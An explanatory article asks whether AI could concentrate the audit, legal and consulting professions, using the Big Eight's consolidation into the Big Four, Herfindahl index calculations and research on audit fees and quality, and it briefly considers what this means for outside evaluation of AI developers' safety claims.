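# Will AI concentrate the professions that check companies, and would that weaken oversight of AI?

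## What professional checks do and how market concentration is measured

Companies hire outside auditors to examine their accounts, lawyers to handle their contracts and disputes, and consultants to recommend changes to how they run. Most of this work serves the company that pays for it. But an audit, in which an outside firm examines a company's accounts and gives a formal opinion on them, exists mainly for investors, lenders and others who cannot inspect the books themselves. The number of very large audit firms fell from eight in the 1980s to four. This is the main precedent for a newer worry that artificial intelligence (AI) will push audit, law and consulting into fewer firms, and that this will weaken the people who might otherwise keep a check on AI.

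### Why outsiders need someone to vouch

Managers know far more about their company than outsiders do, including which customers have stopped paying and which factory is worth less than the accounts imply. Shareholders see only the published accounts. Managers prepare these and have reasons to make them look better than they should, since the accounts can affect their pay, the share price and the company's next loan. Investors who can't tell honest accounts from flattering ones will pay less for shares in both kinds of company, so even an honest company benefits when an outsider whom investors trust has checked its accounts.

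US law requires any company that raises money by selling securities to the public to have an independent accountant audit its financial statements, according to *Audits of Public Companies* (2008), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the research and audit agency of the US Congress. The audit provides "reasonable assurance" that the statements are fair, which is less than a guarantee.

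A 1984 U.S. Supreme Court case clearly shows what auditors do. Arthur Young, an accounting firm that later became part of EY, audited the oil company Amerada Hess. As part of the audit, it judged whether Amerada had set aside enough money for extra tax it might one day owe. The auditors read the books, the tax returns and the case law, heard management's view of the doubtful positions, and assigned each position a cost and a probability. Their working papers therefore showed the weak spots in Amerada's tax return. When the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) found $7,830 of questionable payments and opened a criminal investigation, it demanded the papers, and Amerada told Arthur Young to refuse.

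An appeals court had shielded the papers, comparing them to those lawyers prepare for a client's case. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the comparison. It reasoned that a lawyer is the client's confidential adviser and advocate and should present the client's case in the best light, while an auditor who certifies public accounts owes "ultimate allegiance" to the company's creditors and stockholders and to the investing public.

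The Court also considered the objection that companies would hide things from their auditors if the IRS could read the papers. It answered that an auditor cannot give a clean opinion if management withholds information. The auditor must instead qualify the opinion, issue an adverse one or decline to give one, and any of these warns the market. An auditor's power over a client comes largely from the threat of such an opinion or refusal.

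### Checks and advice

The argument about concentration depends on the difference between checks and advice. A check is an opinion that an expert writes for outsiders about somebody else's claims. Advice is what an expert tells a client for the client's own use. An audit opinion is a check, while consulting, tax planning and most legal work are advice. The line does not follow the professions exactly, since law firms sometimes write formal opinions that lenders rely on. Accountants use the word "assurance" for any paid, formal opinion by an outside party that a claim is reliable, and an audit is one kind of assurance.

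A company that buys a poor strategy from a consultant loses money, eventually notices, and hires someone else. A company that buys a lax audit may be content with it. The losses fall on shareholders, lenders, pensioners and suppliers who had no say in choosing the audit firm and often learn of the failure only when the company collapses. Competition therefore disciplines advisers better than it disciplines firms that check companies. If consulting shrank to a few firms, clients would suffer first, through higher prices and less choice, whereas similar concentration in auditing could also harm people outside the market.

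In practice one firm often sells both audits and other services. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, examined this practice in 2000. Its *Revision of the Commission's Auditor Independence Requirements* estimated that consulting and similar services brought in about half of the US revenue of the five largest accounting firms in 1999, up from 13 percent in 1981. From 1993 to 1999 that revenue grew by an average of 26 percent a year, while audit revenue grew by 9 percent. The SEC considered banning auditors from selling any non-audit services to their audit clients, but instead listed particular services that would disqualify the auditor. One example is valuation, since an auditor that values a client's assets and then audits the accounts containing that figure is checking its own valuation.

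### Independence in fact and in appearance

A checker is independent if it has no ties that would bias its judgment or appear to outsiders to do so. Under the SEC's rule, an auditor is not independent if it is actually biased, or if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts and circumstances would conclude that it could not judge impartially. The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) still includes the reasonable investor test.

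The SEC gave two reasons for requiring auditors to appear independent, even when they are in fact unbiased. First, nobody can observe a state of mind directly, so a regulator has to infer it from outward facts such as shareholdings, family jobs and fees. Second, an audit works only if people believe it. Investors who suspect the auditor will give little weight to even an honest opinion and will be slower to invest. Because anyone can claim to be suspicious, the SEC based the test on what a reasonable and fully informed investor would conclude, which excludes suspicions based on mere rumour.

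The rule says nothing about the most basic tie of all, that the company under examination pays the examiner's bill.

Independence rules also limit which auditors a company can choose. A firm that sells a company one of the forbidden services cannot audit it, so a large business that uses two of the four biggest firms for such work has only the other two left, and either may lack experience in its industry. GAO's *Public Accounting Firms* (2003), which Congress ordered after the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, found that conflicts of interest, independence rules and the need for industry expertise often left large companies with three or fewer eligible auditors.

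### The Big Four and their regulators

The four firms are Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, known as the Big Four. Each has thousands of partners, tens of thousands of staff and offices around the world, and each sells tax and advisory services as well as audits. They audit nearly all of the largest US companies. Other audit firms are called challenger firms, though few of them compete for the largest clients.

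An audit regulator oversees the firms that audit companies. In the United States, this is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Until 2002, the American profession largely supervised itself through its own institute. Congress then created the board in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and gave the SEC power to appoint and remove its members and approve its budget, according to the government's investor guide, *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board*. The PCAOB's four duties are to register the firms that audit public companies, set auditing and independence standards, inspect the firms' work, and investigate and discipline them. Its inspectors read a sample of a firm's audit files, which shareholders cannot do, and judge whether the evidence supports the audit opinion.

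In the UK, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) sets auditing standards and inspects the audits of public interest entities, a legal category that covers companies listed on a regulated market, banks and insurers.

The American board is reorganising. Cohn (2026), in *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*, reported that its chair, Demetrios Logothetis, set out plans in June to revamp the inspection programme and the board's new quality control standard. By August the board was preparing to close the office that represents investors, according to Cohn (2026), in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*. In November it created five specialist enforcement units, which Prickett (2026), in *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct*, described as a way to strengthen its investigations. It is too early to tell whether these changes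 will make the board stricter or more lenient.

### Measuring concentration

Concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market. Competition authorities usually measure it with the Herfindahl index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage market shares of all the firms in the market:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopolist has 100 percent of the market, so the sum of squared market shares is 100², or 10,000, the highest possible value. In a market of many tiny firms, the sum is close to zero. With n firms of equal size, each holds 100/n percent, and the sum is n × (100/n)², or 10,000/n.

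| Equal firms | Share of each | Herfindahl index |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12.5% | 1,250 |
| 6 | 16.7% | 1,667 |
| 5 | 20% | 2,000 |
| 4 | 25% | 2,500 |
| 3 | 33.3% | 3,333 |

Squaring the shares gives large firms extra weight. If four firms have shares of 50, 20, 15 and 15 percent, their index is 2,500 + 400 + 225 + 225 = 3,350, about the same as for three equal firms. Dividing 10,000 by any index value gives the number of equal firms that would produce it, which is often the easiest way to read the figure.

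Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, part of the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market with an index above 1,800 is highly concentrated. A market of five equal firms exceeds that threshold, but a market of six does not. If a merger leaves the index above 1,800 and raises it by more than 100 points, the US competition agencies presume that the merger is illegal unless the firms show otherwise. The threshold was also 1,800 from 1982 until 2010, when the agencies raised it. The presumption then required an index above 2,500 and an increase of more than 200 (Congressional Research Service, 2024). Four equal firms would have put a market exactly at 2,500, and any inequality between them would have pushed it higher. The 1,800 threshold is still in use, and Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026), a guide for practising lawyers, describes the 2023 guidelines as continuing to shape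 merger review.

When two firms merge, the index rises by twice the product of their shares. A merger between two of four equal firms adds 2 × 25 × 25 = 1,250 points, raising the index from 2,500 to 3,750. If one of the four failed instead and its clients spread evenly over the other three, the index would reach only 3,333, even though both cases leave three firms.

The same formula shows how a market can become concentrated even if no single deal looks alarming. In a roll-up, a buyer, usually with private equity money, builds a large firm out of many small ones. Suppose a firm with 5 percent of the market buys twenty rivals with half a percent each. Each purchase adds at most 14.5 points, but together they add 195 and leave the buyer with 15 percent of the market. Chambers lists serial acquisitions among the factors that the 2023 guidelines give more weight.

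The index depends on how the market is defined. GAO found that in 2003 the Big Four audited 78 percent of US public companies, but those companies accounted for 99 percent of public company sales. The index also ignores the tools that sellers use. If a thousand small firms all ran the same AI model, the index would be near zero, but a flaw in the model could mislead all of them in the same way. A high value does not prove that competition has failed. GAO ran a simple model in which clients chose auditors on price alone, and it produced market shares similar to the real ones.

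### The claim in four links

The worry about AI and the professions is a chain of four claims:

1. AI raises the advantage of size.
2. Firms therefore merge or leave the market.
3. Fewer firms means weaker checks.
4. Weaker professional checks mean weaker human oversight of AI.

Any of the four steps can fail. If each had a 70 percent chance of holding, given that the ones before it held, all four would hold about 24 percent of the time. The 70 percent figure is only an illustration, but a series of plausible steps can still be unlikely as a whole.

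Large firms may have an advantage in using AI because they can spread its fixed cost, meaning a cost that does not grow with the number of clients, over more work. An AI system that costs $100 million to build costs $10,000 per client for a firm with 10,000 clients, and $1 million per client for a firm with 100. Partners in the big accounting mergers of the 1980s and 1990s told GAO that one motive was economies of scale as they modernised their technology. The argument weakens if small firms can rent equally good AI from a model provider, a company that develops general AI models and sells access to them, and pay only for what they use.

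Large firms with lower costs will not necessarily drive out smaller ones. Competition authorities can block mergers, and some clients will pay more for a local firm that knows them. Small firms may also find work that the large ones do not want.

The claim that fewer firms means weaker checks is the most contested of the four. A firm with fewer rivals risks less by doing mediocre work, and a regulator may hesitate to close one of the last few firms able to audit a global bank. But a company that dislikes its auditor's opinion also has fewer firms to turn to for a more favorable one, and a very large firm depends less on any single client. In 2003, GAO found no research linking consolidation to changes in audit quality or independence. In 2008, it judged that concentration was having no significant adverse effect, but warned that losing another large firm would further narrow companies' choices.

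Weaker professional checks could weaken oversight of AI in two ways. First, accountants and lawyers help review what AI systems produce, such as reconciled ledgers and draft contracts, so a decline in their skill or candour would let more AI errors through. Second, AI companies make claims about the safety of their own products, which outsiders are as badly placed to test as shareholders are to test a balance sheet. An AI evaluator, an outside body that tests AI models or examines their developers' safety practices, checks these claims somewhat as an auditor checks accounts. If evaluators come from the same few professional firms, weaknesses in those firms would also affect AI evaluation. If they develop separately, as laboratories, non-profits or government institutes, the audit market could deteriorate without affecting them, and the concern would be concentration among the evaluators themselves.

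## How audit went from eight large firms to four

In the mid-1980s eight accounting firms, known as the Big Eight, audited nearly all large American companies. They were Arthur Andersen, Arthur Young, Coopers & Lybrand, Deloitte Haskins & Sells, Ernst & Whinney, Peat Marwick Mitchell, Price Waterhouse and Touche Ross. By the end of 2002 only four large firms remained. Three were lost to mergers and one to a criminal indictment.

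### Two rounds of mergers and a collapse

In 1987 Peat Marwick Mitchell, one of the eight, merged with KMG Main Hurdman, the American affiliate of the European firm Klynveld Main Goerdeler. This first big merger left the number of large firms at eight. The merged firm, KPMG, became the largest accounting firm in the world, with a more extensive European network than any of the other seven.

Six of the eight firms explored mergers in 1989, according to GAO's 2003 study. In June, Ernst & Whinney, ranked fourth in the United States by revenue, merged with sixth-ranked Arthur Young to form Ernst & Young, which became the largest firm. In August, the two smallest, Deloitte Haskins & Sells and Touche Ross, formed Deloitte & Touche, which ranked third. Andersen and Price Waterhouse also planned a merger, which would have left five firms, but called it off in September.

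Price Waterhouse and Coopers & Lybrand proposed a merger in 1997, and the leaders of Ernst & Young and KPMG soon announced another. The US Department of Justice and the European Commission began reviewing both proposals. Ernst & Young and KPMG then withdrew, while the other two firms merged in 1998 as PricewaterhouseCoopers, now PwC. That left five firms until 2002, when Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, broke up after its indictment for obstruction of justice. If Ernst & Young and KPMG had merged, Andersen's breakup would have left three firms instead of four.

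| Year | Large firms | Public company sales audited by the top four | Public companies audited by the top four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 8 | 63% | 51% |
| 1997 | 6 | 71% | 65% |
| 2002 | 4 | 99% | 78% |

The Big Eight already audited 98 percent of sales in 1988, including 35 percent audited by the fifth to eighth largest firms. The large firms' gains in the sales column therefore did not come from small firms, which had almost none of this business to lose. The mergers halved the number of firms that shared the business.

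The Herfindahl index measures how much each step concentrated the market. GAO's shares for 1988 give an index of about 1,300, close to the 1,250 that eight equal firms would give. Ernst & Whinney had 11 percent and Arthur Young 7 percent, so their merger added 2 × 11 × 7 = 154 points. The merger of Deloitte, with 9 percent, and Touche Ross, with 8 percent, added another 144. The index was then around 1,600, still under the 1,800 at which the US authorities called a market highly concentrated. The PwC merger raised it above 1,800, since five firms that share 99 percent of a market can't have an index below 1,960. After Andersen's collapse, GAO calculated an index of 2,566.

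### Why the firms merged

Current and former partners of the merged firms told GAO that the growth of multinational clients was a driving force behind the mergers. As trade barriers fell, large American companies opened operations abroad and wanted auditors who could follow them. All of the Big Eight had some foreign offices, but each had gaps. Ernst & Whinney was strong around the Pacific Rim, where Arthur Young was not. Price Waterhouse had a network in South America, and Coopers & Lybrand had one in Europe. Merging with a compatible firm filled the gaps at once, while building offices country by country would have taken years.

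Firms also merged to pay for technology. They were moving to computer-based systems, developing new ways of auditing and training staff to use both, all of which required a lot of money up front. A larger firm could spread that cost more widely, but the partners also described trouble raising the money at all. A client could issue shares or bonds to buy new computers, whereas an accounting partnership relied mostly on its partners' own capital. Merging pooled the capital of two sets of partners. Some of the apparent economy of scale in technology therefore came from a shortage of capital, and a firm with outside investors might have bought the same systems without merging.

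Some firms merged to gain expertise they lacked. Ernst & Whinney specialised in healthcare and Arthur Young in technology companies. Price Waterhouse dominated energy audits, while Coopers & Lybrand dominated telecommunications. Clients were using derivatives and other complicated financial arrangements, and some firms believed that companies increasingly chose auditors for their specialist knowledge. Consulting also mattered, growing from 11 percent of the Big Eight's revenue in 1975 to 45 percent of the remaining five firms' revenue in 1998. The Deloitte merger joined a firm with a large audit and tax practice to one strong in management consulting.

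Finally, firms merged to keep their rank. Some feared that their foreign affiliates would leave for a larger network if they fell behind. When the seventh and eighth largest firms merged and became the third largest, Coopers & Lybrand was the second smallest of the remaining six. It kept that rank until it merged with the smallest, Price Waterhouse. Each merger therefore gave the other firms another reason to merge.

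This happened in a market that had recently become more competitive. Until the 1970s, rules set by the profession and state boards stopped accountants from advertising, soliciting clients or bidding against each other on price. Federal agencies and individual professionals challenged the rules in court, and the profession relaxed them. Large companies still seldom changed auditors to save money, but the threat of a cheaper offer kept fees down. Partners told GAO they hoped economies of scale would make up for shrinking profit margins.

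These accounts come from people who arranged or lived through the mergers. They had reason to describe the mergers as a service to clients, and were unlikely to tell a government investigator that the aim was to have fewer rivals. They also described gains the partners expected, and expected savings from mergers often fail to appear. The motives are plausible, but the interviews can't show how much of the consolidation each one caused.

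### Why no new large firm appeared

A fifth firm would have had to grow several times larger to match the Big Four, even if easy profits gave it a reason to try. In 2002 KPMG, the smallest of the Big Four in the United States, had revenue of $3.2 billion and about 12,500 staff, while Grant Thornton, the next largest firm, had $400 million and about 2,400. GAO also simulated mergers among the smaller firms and found that the combined firm would generally still lack the resources to compete seriously for larger clients.

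Size was only one of the barriers that GAO identified:

- **Staff and expertise.** Worldwide, the Big Four averaged almost three times as many partners as the next three firms and more than five times as many other professional staff. A global bank needs hundreds of auditors in dozens of countries at the same time of year.
- **Reputation.** Investors and bankers knew the Big Four and hesitated to recommend a firm they did not know.
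- **Litigation.** Shareholders sue auditors when a large company fails. Many of the firms just below the Big Four said that the legal risk and the cost of insurance made large audits less attractive than other ways to grow.
- **Capital.** Partnerships could raise little outside money, so a smaller firm had trouble paying for the offices and systems it would need before it had the clients.
- **State licensing.** American states license accountants separately, which makes it slower and more expensive to expand across the country.

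Several of these obstacles reinforce each other. A firm can't justify hiring specialists in oil company accounts until it audits an oil company, and an oil company won't hire the firm until it has those specialists. In 2003, 130 of the 147 large public companies that answered GAO's question said they would not consider an auditor outside the Big Four, and most of those cited technical skill or knowledge of their industry as a reason.

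When GAO surveyed smaller firms for its 2008 study, over 70 percent said they were not seeking large public companies as clients. The obstacle they mentioned most often was finding qualified staff. The term "barrier to entry" is therefore slightly misleading for audit. Some firms wanted large clients and could not win them, but many looked at the risks and the cost of the necessary staff and decided they were better off with the clients they had.

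### Large and small clients went different ways

The Big Four's hold on the market was much weaker further down. In 2002 the index was above 1,800 for companies with sales over $100 million and below it for smaller ones. Over the next four years the gap widened, as GAO found when it sorted public companies by revenue:

| Annual revenue of client | Big Four share, 2002 | Big Four share, 2006 | Big Four clients, 2002 | Big Four clients, 2006 |
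|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over $1 billion | 98% | 98% | 1,211 | 1,513 |
| $500 million to $1 billion | 95% | 92% | 498 | 516 |
| $100 million to $500 million | 90% | 71% | 1,190 | 907 |
| Under $100 million | 44% | 22% | 1,606 | 794 |

The Big Four lost half of their smallest clients in four years and gained about 300 of the largest. GAO had suggested in 2003 that the four might become choosier about small clients that paid little or carried more risk. New rules under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act also added work by requiring auditors to examine large companies' internal controls, the procedures that prevent errors and fraud in their books. Firms with a limited number of trained people had good reason to assign them to the clients that paid the highest fees.

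In GAO's 2008 survey, almost 60 percent of large companies said they had too few accounting firms to choose from, while about 75 percent of the smallest were satisfied with their choice.

### The British market since 2020

In the UK the Big Four have also moved towards the largest clients, over a longer period. They lost more than half of their UK-listed audit clients in twenty years, while the total market value of the companies they audit more than doubled, according to Bloomberg Law's *Big Four Firms Halve UK Clients Across 20 Years* (2026), which uses data from Adviser Rankings, a publisher of auditor league tables. The average client is therefore worth more than four times as much, partly because of inflation and rising share prices. BDO, the country's fifth-largest accounting firm, rose from sixth to second by number of listed clients.

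Challenger firms increased their share of public interest entity audits from 22 percent in 2020 to 40 percent in 2024, according to the FRC's *Audit market and competition developments* (2025). Together they now do more of these audits than any single Big Four firm, but the Big Four still earned 91 percent of the fees. The average fee for these audits was about £1 million in 2024, so these shares imply an average of roughly £1.5 million for a Big Four audit and a little over £200,000 for a challenger's.

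The gap between challengers' share of audits and their share of fees is wider in the FTSE 350, which covers the 350 largest companies on the London Stock Exchange. Challengers had 13 percent of those audits in 2024 and 2 percent of the fees. The ten most expensive audits made up 31 percent of total fees, so a challenger can win the audits of a dozen mid-sized companies without visibly changing the fee shares.

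In 2024 Deloitte earned 24 percent of FTSE 350 audit fees, EY 23, KPMG 24 and PwC 27. The Herfindahl index is therefore

24² + 23² + 24² + 27² = 576 + 529 + 576 + 729 = 2,410

The challengers' 2 percent share adds at most 4 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of market concentration. The total is close to the 2,500 that four equal firms would produce and far above the 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market in the American merger guidelines.

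The market for auditing all public interest entities looks highly concentrated when measured by fees, but fairly open when measured by the number of audits in the same year. Based on shares of fees, the concentration index is about 2,140. Based on shares of audits, the Big Four contribute only 971 points, and dozens of challengers share the remaining 40 percent of audits. Unless one challenger has most of that 40 percent, the index is not much above 1,000. Fees are the better guide to which firms can audit a multinational bank, while the number of audits better indicates how much choice an ordinary listed company has.

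Large companies rarely leave the Big Four when they change auditor. In 2024, 29 FTSE 350 companies switched, and all moved from one Big Four firm to another. There were 12 such moves in 2023, and no FTSE 350 company left the Big Four for a challenger that year either. The FRC advises caution in interpreting this trend because few companies may have an opportunity to switch in any one year.

More recent counts suggest that the challengers' advance among the largest 350 companies has stalled. In May 2026 mid-sized firms audited three FTSE 100 companies and 43 in the FTSE 250, the next 250 by size, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Big Four Firms Dominate UK Audit Market, Smaller Firms Gain Work* (2026). Those 46 companies are 13 percent of the 350, the same share the FRC found in both 2023 and 2024. Mid-sized firms still audit far more FTSE 250 companies than in 2016, when they audited only nine.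 BDO accounts for much of the growth, with 24 FTSE 250 clients, up from two.

The FRC's newest statistics are more encouraging for challengers, but they may overstate the gain. Umesh (2026) reported in *UK accountancy student numbers rise despite global decline* that the five largest firms outside the Big Four audited nearly 18 percent of the FTSE 250 in 2025, up from about 13 percent in 2024. But in 2024 those five had 33 FTSE 250 clients and other challengers had 13, which together made 18.4 percent, according to the FRC's *Key Facts and Trends in the Accountancy Profession 2025* (2025). Some of the five's gain in 2025 may therefore have come from other challengers, or from a change in which firms made the top five, since the FRC picks them by their number of listed clients. The figures also depend on what firms report, which the FRC does not check, and its *Key Facts and Trends in the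 Accountancy Profession 2026* (2026) covers only 30 of the 33 firms it approached.

Meanwhile, the number of registered audit firms in the UK fell by almost a third in five years, from 5,007 in 2020 to 3,760 in 2024 and 3,421 in 2025. In 2024, 172 firms applied to join the register and 430 gave up their registration. Only part of the fall is consolidation, because firms also leave when their partners retire or when they drop auditing and keep their tax clients. Still, the lower end of the British market is losing audit firms while becoming less dependent on the Big Four.

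### The American market in 2026

The American figures for March 2026 follow a similar pattern. Ideagen's *Who audits public companies 2026* (2026) covers 230 audit firms and 6,286 companies registered with the SEC. The Big Four audit about 90 percent of "large accelerated filers", the SEC's category for the biggest listed companies, and their share drops steeply among smaller companies. In 2006 they audited 98 percent of companies with revenue over $1 billion, but that is a different category, so we can't tell from these figures whether their share has fallen.

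Deloitte has the most clients, with 926, followed by EY with 799, PwC with 744 and KPMG with 639 (Jenkins 2026, *Who Audits Public Companies?*). Together they audit about half of all registered companies, excluding special purpose acquisition companies (SPACs), which are shell companies that raise money from investors to buy a private business. Deloitte and KPMG each gained more than 20 clients in a year, while EY lost 70. Among the smaller firms, recent mergers brought Baker Tilly into the top ten for the first time.

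The Big Four audit no SPACs, but the market for auditing them is still very concentrated. One mid-sized firm, WithumSmith+Brown, audits 51 percent of SPACs, and two others audit 10 percent each. These three firms alone contribute 51² + 10² + 10² = 2,801 points to the index, which makes this market more concentrated than the one for auditing the FTSE 350. SPACs are only about 4 percent of registered companies, and a SPAC has little to audit until it buys something, so other firms could probably enter this market more easily than the market for auditing global banks.

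### What the precedent implies for forecasts about AI

The number of large audit firms halved mostly because they merged with each other. Small firms later gained ground among small clients, although someone in 1985 who considered only computers might have predicted that large firms would build better systems and drive them out. If AI has a similar effect, the most likely result is a merger between leading firms, with smaller firms surviving below them.

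GAO's interviews suggest that technology was one cause of those mergers, but there is no good way to tell how large a cause. Without it, multinational clients would still have wanted auditors in many countries, and firms that had fallen in the rankings would still have wanted to climb back. Andersen's indictment had nothing to do with the cost of computers. Technology's importance is also in doubt because auditors of small companies needed computers too, yet in 2002 the market was highly concentrated only for companies with sales above $100 million. Those companies' auditors were most likely to need foreign networks, specialists and a famous name.

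AI would affect some of the old barriers more than others. It could help a small firm that is short of staff or specialist knowledge. It would help much less if investors don't know the firm, or if the firm can't afford insurance against a lawsuit by the shareholders of a failed bank. Large companies could still invite only the Big Four to bid, even if a challenger had excellent AI tools.

However, the growth of small firms since 2002 is weak evidence that they could have beaten the Big Four on cost, because the Big Four seem to have given up many small clients to put their staff on better-paid work. If AI let a large firm audit a small company with very few staff, those clients might become worth having again. The Big Four could then return to this part of the market, and the split between firms that audit large companies and firms that audit small ones could disappear.

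## What concentration did to audit fees and audit quality

If having fewer firms weakens the checks on companies, the fall from eight large audit firms to four should show up in the cost or quality of audits. Fees are easy to track because listed companies publish them. Quality is much harder to measure, because careful and careless audits usually end in the same clean opinion, and most accounts would be honest even without an audit.

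### Measuring something that outsiders rarely see

The usual definition of audit quality, from the accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo (1981), is the chance, as the market judges it, that an auditor both discovers a breach in a client's accounting and reports it. Sirois, Marmousez and Simunic (2016), in *Auditor Size and Audit Quality Revisited*, treat discovery as a matter of competence and reporting as a matter of independence. Suppose one auditor finds 90 percent of serious errors but reports only half of those, while another finds 60 percent and reports them all. The first reports 45 percent of all serious errors and the second reports 60 percent. A merger that gave a firm better specialists could therefore still leave investors worse off if it made the firm less independent.

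Nobody outside a company knows how many errors there were to find, so researchers rely on indirect measures, each with its own fault.

| Measure | What it records | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Restatements | Companies' later corrections of accounts they had already published | It misses every error that nobody discovered |
| Abnormal accruals | The part of profit that rests on accounting judgement and departs from what a statistical model predicts | Fast growth or an unusual business can produce the same gap without any manipulation |
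| Going-concern warnings | Auditors' statements that a client may not survive the coming year | The number depends on how many clients are in trouble, and a nervous auditor can issue too many |
| Inspection failures | A regulator's judgement that the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion | The rate depends on which files inspectors choose and how strict they are |
| Audit fees | The price, as a sign of how much work the auditor did | A firm with few rivals can charge more for the same work |

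Accruals are the difference between a company's profit and its cash flow. For example, a company that delivers goods in December and is paid in March records the profit in December. Most accruals are legitimate, but managers who need a better year can book sales early or overestimate how many customers will pay. Researchers estimate the accruals they would expect from a company's sales and equipment, and treat the remainder, called abnormal accruals, as a sign of manipulation, though much of it is probably noise.

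Inspection failures can also mislead, though they look more direct because a trained inspector has read the file. The PCAOB (2026) cautions in its report on Deloitte that a deficiency does not necessarily mean the client's accounts are wrong. The auditor may have reached the right answer on too little evidence. The CAQ, the profession's own body, adds in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* that inspectors focus on selected audits and risky areas, so the results may not represent all of a firm's work.

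### Why concentration could help or harm

The oldest argument for large audit firms is that they have more to lose from a bad audit. A firm with a thousand clients that signs off fraudulent accounts risks its reputation with the other 999, and shareholders will sue it because it can pay. A firm with ten clients has less reputation and money at stake. Sirois and colleagues object that this argument takes a firm's size as given, so it can't explain why a few firms became so large while thousands stayed small.

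Another explanation draws on the work of the economist John Sutton. Audit firms can spend money on training, standard audit programmes and advertising, and the cost does not depend on how many audits they do. Suppose a training programme costs $50 million and lets a firm earn an extra $20,000 on each audit. A firm with 5,000 audits earns an extra $100 million, for a net gain of $50 million, while a firm with 500 earns an extra $10 million and loses $40 million overall. The large firm invests, its large rivals have to match it, and the cost of competing at that level rises. This spending grows with the market, so the market never supports many more large firms. Smaller firms survive by competing mainly on their auditors' labour.

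Under this account, a few firms can dominate the market and still compete hard, and the same investments produce both their size and their quality. A finding that concentrated markets had better audits would therefore not show that concentration caused the improvement. Sirois and colleagues summarize earlier work by Penno and Walther that gives the theory some support. Penno and Walther compared local American markets for auditing, legal services and advertising. Auditing was generally the most concentrated of the three, and more so in the largest local markets, whereas in many industries a bigger market has room for more firms.

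The theory assumes that clients want good audits, a weakness that Sirois and colleagues acknowledge. Managers who influence the choice of auditor may prefer one who asks fewer questions, and a firm could then win business by investing in the appearance of quality.

Concentration could harm audits because a firm that is unlikely to lose a client has less reason to work hard for it or hold down the price. In GAO's 2008 survey, 82 percent of large public companies saw their choice of auditor as limited to three or fewer firms. But the lack of alternatives also protects an auditor who says no to a client, because the client's threat to go elsewhere is less credible.

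Regulation makes these effects harder to separate. Bleibtreu and Stefani (2021), in *Audit Regulations, Audit Market Structure, and Financial Reporting Quality*, give the example of the ban on selling consulting to audit clients. The ban should make auditors more independent, because they no longer risk losing consulting fees by issuing an unfavourable opinion. It also reduces what audit firms earn, and if some leave the market as a result, the rest become more dominant. Auditors also lose whatever they learned about the client from consulting. If audit quality changes after such a ban, researchers can't easily tell which of these effects was responsible. Bleibtreu and Stefani describe the evidence on whether concentration goes with lower quality as mixed, and think this difficulty may be one reason.

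### Fees

For its 2008 study, GAO built a statistical model to test whether the shrinking number of large audit firms had caused the sharp rise in fees that public companies paid from 2000 to 2006. The model estimated the percentage differences in fees associated with market concentration, new auditing requirements and other factors. In one version, GAO compared each company only with itself in other years, to remove the effect of lasting differences between companies, such as how complicated their businesses were. GAO concluded that factors other than concentration appeared to explain the increase. The people it interviewed mostly blamed extra audit work and the cost of hiring and keeping qualified staff.

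This is useful evidence against the simplest explanation, that the large firms raised their prices when their number fell from five to four, but it isn't conclusive. That number changed only once in those years, in 2002, when Congress also passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created a great deal of new audit work. After that, all large companies had the same four firms to choose from. Comparing industries could still show whether concentration raised fees, but an increase across all industries would be hard to distinguish from the cost of the new rules.

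Numan and Willekens (2012), in *An Empirical Test of Spatial Competition in the Audit Market*, divided the American audit market by industry and metropolitan area and compared the Big Four's market shares within each segment. Clients paid more when their auditor specialised in their industry and when it was far ahead of its closest competitor. For example, if the leading auditor of hospitals in one city has 40 percent of the market and the second has 38, a hospital there has a real alternative. If the second has 15, the leader can charge more, although its own share is no larger. Some of the extra fee may pay for expertise that the rival lacks, but the hospital also pays more because it has no close substitute.

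Will Ciconte and Andrew Kitto's *Profit Persistence in the U.S. Audit Market* (2025) uses confidential data that audit firms reported to the PCAOB about individual Big Four audits from 2008 to 2016. The data include realisation rates, the share of its standard charges that a firm actually collects. In economic theory, unusually high profits soon disappear in a competitive market because rivals offer to do the job for less. So the researchers measured how far each audit's profitability was from that of other audits in the same year, and how well that gap predicted the next year's gap. An audit that earned 10 points above the average one year and 8 points above it the next would have kept most of its advantage.

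Some offices did keep earning unusual profits year after year, which suggests that competition among the four is imperfect. But where profits were more persistent, auditors worked fewer hours and the audits looked better, judged by restatements, inspection findings and abnormal accruals. In *Fewer Auditors in the Game, Perfectly Fine Audits?*, on the accounting news site Going Concern, Ciconte explained that some auditors develop skills and processes that a rival can't copy, so clients stay and the auditors keep the profit.

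The pattern could also come partly from the clients. A company with tidy books and honest managers needs fewer audit hours, rarely restates its accounts and gives inspectors little to criticise. It is also a profitable client while it stays that way. Ciconte and Kitto are cautious about cause and effect, but their study does make it hard to argue that every sign of weak competition is also a sign of weak auditing.

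### Audit quality in concentrated markets

Two well-known studies compared American metropolitan areas and reached opposite conclusions. In *Audit Market Concentration and Auditor Tolerance for Earnings Management*, Boone, Khurana and Raman (2012) found that companies used abnormal accruals to reach earnings targets more often where the local audit market was more concentrated. They interpreted this as a sign that auditors let more questionable judgements pass when they face less competition.

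*Does a Lack of Choice Lead to Lower Quality?* (Newton, Wang and Wilkins, 2013) used restatements to measure audit quality. Companies were more likely to restate their accounts in areas where auditors faced more competition, so by this measure audits were better in more concentrated markets.

Both findings could be right. A company can make optimistic accruals within the accounting rules, but a restatement usually means it broke them. An auditor with a secure position might let a client shade its estimates but refuse to accept a plain error. Competition might also affect how many errors are discovered. Companies probably change auditors more often where they have more choice, and a new auditor will find mistakes that the previous one missed. Restatements would then be more common even if the original audits were no worse.

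Comparing local markets, such as Denver and Atlanta, would also miss any effect concentration has on how a whole firm behaves. The same Big Four firms work in nearly every large American city, with the same manuals, training and national reputation.

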